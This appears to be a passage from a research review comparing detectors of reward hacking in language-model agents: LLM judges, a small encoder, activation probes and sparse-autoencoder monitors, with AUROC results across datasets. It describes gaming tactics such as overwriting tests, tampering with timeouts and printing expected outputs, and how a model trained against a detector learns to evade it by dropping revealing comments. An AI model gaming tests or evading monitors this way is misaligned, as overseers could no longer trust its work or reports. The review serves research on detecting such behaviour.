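The four judges failed mostly by missing gamed responses. The share they caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points, enough to explain nearly all of the lost accuracy.

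The gap doesn't establish that judges struggle with long agent records, because the two groups of datasets also differ in their tasks, their kinds of gaming, how researchers elicited the gaming and how they checked the labels. Quan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

Their results by category suggest that most of the gap comes from the TRACE dataset. They put 407 of MALT's 419 units in a category called deception, which includes nothing from the other five datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 91% of that category. Its accuracy on MALT and TRACE together was 80%, so it must have been right on only about 72% of TRACE. Long records with tool use can't fully explain the gap, because MALT has them too.

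The TRACE dataset has 517 records, which Claude Opus 4.5 produced on request with simulated tools. Its labels distinguish 54 kinds of gaming, with about five gamed records for each. Judges might find the dataset hard because of this variety or because of its artificial format. Quan and colleagues report that the dataset's creators found judges did better when they saw groups of contrasting records, which fits the success of group comparisons in Hodoscope.

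MALT may be harder than Quan and colleagues' results suggest. They left out 153 of its 572 runs because their records were longer than 32,000 tokens. They also count sabotage as gaming, although an agent that deliberately does a task badly isn't trying to raise its score.

### What judges recognise

These tests don't measure how judges handle unfamiliar gaming, because nothing was held out. The datasets are public, so the judges may have seen them in training. The four judges in the top rows of the table were right on 98% to 100% of the units about overwriting a test, one of the best-known tricks. On the 43 units about tampering with the surrounding system, such as changing a timeout, they were right on only 54% to 72%, though this range is rough because there were so few units.

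A judge that doesn't know an exploit may overlook it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the "git log" command. Telling the judge what to look for can help. Examples found through Hodoscope raised the AUROC of weaker judges by up to 6.5 points. But Zhong and colleagues took the examples from the same benchmark as the test, so the gain shows only that a judge can find more of a known kind of gaming.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the text it receives. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. Quan and colleagues also had a model select suspicious passages for the judge. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it selected the passages itself and 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano selected them. This filtering seems especially risky for a new loophole, because the judge never receives the relevant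 passages if the selecting model misses them.

### Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth

Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES or NO when asked whether a response was gamed. They held out one dataset at a time, so the task, the gaming model and the loophole could all differ between training and testing.

| Dataset held out | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
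|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE dataset | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (computing tasks with an exposed answer file) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped on five of the six datasets and produced an average gain, but without the Jozdien dataset the average change is slightly negative.

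Jozdien and School of Reward Hacks cover the same two categories, padded writing and code that games its tests, yet training helped most on Jozdien and hurt only on School of Reward Hacks. This may be because School of Reward Hacks mostly pairs a gamed and an honest response to the same prompt, so a detector can't use the prompt as a clue. Jozdien's gamed and honest responses are unpaired, and a detector might be able to tell them apart by style. However, Matonski's responses are also paired, and training did no harm there.

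An easier test can also be very misleading. The detector's AUROC was 0.997 when all six datasets contributed training examples and only the prompts were new, but the same detector scored 0.445, worse than guessing, on multiple-choice questions about gaming.

Even after training on thousands of labelled examples, the small model averaged 0.895, below the 0.951 of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had no such training. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the small model, because Quan and colleagues cut the middle out of any input longer than 4,096 tokens. The small model also became more confident in its mistakes, and its average log loss, which gives confident errors heavy weight, rose from 0.55 to 1.37.

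### A small encoder against a frontier judge

Judges cost money for every record they read. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained an encoder with only 14 million parameters to do the same job on a laptop. They estimate, but have not measured, the cost per record at about a cent with GPT-5.4 as the judge and about a ten-thousandth of a cent with their encoder.

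The records come from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of runs by three models on command-line tasks with known loopholes. In the gamed runs, the prompt told the agent to look for an exploit. The dataset's creators had a language model rewrite the agent's messages to hide this instruction, but Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of the rewritten runs still contained signs of it, and excluded those runs.

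Each run has three yes-or-no facts: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the prompt had told the agent to hack. If $R_i$ lists these facts for run i, the encoder turns the run into a point $f(\tau_i)$ on a sphere of radius 1, and training aims for

$$\lVert f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_j) \rVert_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\lVert R_i - R_j \rVert_1 .$$

The right-hand side is two thirds of the number of facts on which two runs differ. A successful hack and an honest run by an agent not told to hack differ on two facts, so their points should be 4/3 apart. A linear classifier then separates hacks from other runs by their position on the sphere.

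The detector, an encoder, had an AUROC of 0.947 on tasks it had not seen in training. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, scored 0.951 on a smaller set that excluded runs in which an agent was told to hack but did not earn a reward by doing so. The detector scored 0.965 on that smaller set. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%.

The encoder therefore at least matches a frontier judge on this benchmark, but it had the large advantage of training on 5,689 labelled runs by the same three models, while the judge had only a prompt. Belenky and colleagues held out tasks but not models or kinds of loophole, and they note that nobody has tested the encoder on other agents.

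The first encoder also depends heavily on what the agent writes about its work. A second encoder, trained only on task descriptions, commands and terminal output, had an AUROC of 0.763 and caught 23% of hacks at the same false-positive rate. Terminal Wrench's own judges, tested on a larger set of runs without the agent's messages, had an AUROC of 0.917 and caught 44%. When a language model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the first encoder had caught, the encoder missed 7 of them. Changing one token in an artificial input raised the encoder's estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%.

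GPT-5.4 gave the runs left out of the judge's test a median suspicion score of 0.94, although Belenky and colleagues label them all as clean. About half of these runs earned no reward. Belenky and colleagues describe those as refusals that failed, but Quan and colleagues exclude the same group as ambiguous because it can include failed attempts to cheat. If it does, some of the judge's apparent false alarms are correct, and the encoder has learned to overlook unsuccessful gaming.

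### Failed attempts

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice of label matters. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In one setting the model could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, and a rule labelled the rest negative.

In the setting with editable tests, 2,478 of the 15,200 test attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. Detectors trained to recognise any shortcut ranked shortcuts above honest work with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.998. Those trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, so most of them tended to rank failed shortcuts below honest work. A developer who labels gaming by whether it raised the score may get a detector with the same flaw.

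Jiang and colleagues also avoid the pooling problem by comparing only attempts at the same problem and then averaging the scores over problems. Of their detectors that need no extra run of the language model, the best combines activations with simple features of the final files. It scored 0.997 on problems it had not seen, but the file features alone scored 0.985, so most of this gaming was visible in the code.

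### A new kind of shortcut

Jiang and colleagues also evaluated detectors on a different kind of loophole from the one most common in the training data. They trained the detectors only on attempts with editable tests, where nearly all the gaming consists of changing the tests. They then evaluated the detectors on attempts with read-only tests, where the model could cheat only in its solution, for instance by printing the expected outputs. Each detector scores every token using the model's activations, and the detectors differ in how they combine the scores.

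| How the detector combines token scores | Familiar: test edits | Unfamiliar: cheating in the solution | The same cheating, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Average of all | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 tokens | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Average with learned weights | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.995 |

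All five detectors did well on test edits, but their scores on the unfamiliar cheating ranged from 0.959 to barely better than guessing. The detector that did best on familiar gaming was one of the two worst on unfamiliar gaming, so a developer could not have used the first column to choose among them. This is the clearest evidence here on new loopholes because the gaming model and the type of programming problem stayed the same. However, it covers only one change of loophole, and the prompts also differed.

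Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge, scored 0.995 on the cheating in solutions, better than any detector trained only on test edits. But its prompt gave printing the expected outputs as an example of a shortcut, so this didn't test the judge on an unfamiliar kind of cheating. The prompt also mentioned test edits, and the judge scored only 0.672 on those, so describing a loophole to a weak judge doesn't guarantee that it will recognise one.

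The labels for the coding model are debatable because, with read-only tests, its prompts explicitly counted recognising the example inputs and printing the outputs as success. The model was arguably following instructions. Without that permission, shortcuts fell from about 22% of attempts to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). The activation detectors still caught roughly 70% to 86% of those 37 at thresholds chosen on the main test set. They seem to handle new prompt wording better than a new kind of cheating.

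### Detecting how a model was trained

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) ran a related test on activations in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on School of Reward Hacks and the other on ordinary instructions. They passed the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained linear classifiers to tell which version had produced each token, and the monitor averaged the classifiers' estimates over the response.

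Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on model versions trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% gaming data. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of GPT-4o, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. They held out the mixtures, but all the gaming data came from the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect new loopholes.

The classifiers' labels show which training a model had, not whether a response is gamed. A gaming model's honest responses are therefore labeled as gaming in the classifiers' training data, and the monitor may partly be detecting traces of the fine-tuning. The test also can't show that the monitor beats a judge, because it uses the judge's verdicts as the correct answers. The monitor's practical advantage is speed, since it produces a running estimate while the model is still writing.

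### Gaming that adapts to the detector

A familiar kind of gaming can become unfamiliar if a model trains against the detector. Jiang and colleagues used several of their detectors as penalties in reinforcement learning, with read-only tests. One was a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the code. Its AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. Earlier cheats often had comments that identified the shortcut, but the new ones had few comments. A detector based on activations, not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the new cheats.

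Penalties based on activations were more robust. With strong penalties, 1% to 5% of passing solutions involved cheating, compared with 82% to 91% without a penalty. With the weakest penalty, the share was still 81%. The runs lasted at most 360 steps, and the penalty was the model's only incentive to evade the detector.

### Putting unsupervised detectors to the same test

None of these studies compares an unsupervised detector with a judge on a loophole that is new to both. GRIFT beat its judges by a wide margin, but those judges were models from 2024. On Terminal Wrench, Belenky and colleagues clustered their encoder's outputs with HDBSCAN, had a language model name the clusters, and used the names as extra labels for further training. The clusters were almost unrelated to which runs were hacks, with an adjusted mutual information of 0.054 (0 means no relation beyond chance, and 1 means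 a perfect match). This result is discouraging for clustering, but it comes from a single design that was abandoned.

RH-Detect can't easily be used to compare judges with methods that need a model's activations or gradients. Most of its gamed responses come from models whose weights are not public, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, so only the companies that made them can compute either. The attempts that Jiang and colleagues collected are better suited because they come from Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. A researcher could run spectral signatures, GRIFT and a current judge on those attempts, without describing the kind of cheating in the judge's prompt, and compare how much of the cheating each one finds at the same false-positive rate.
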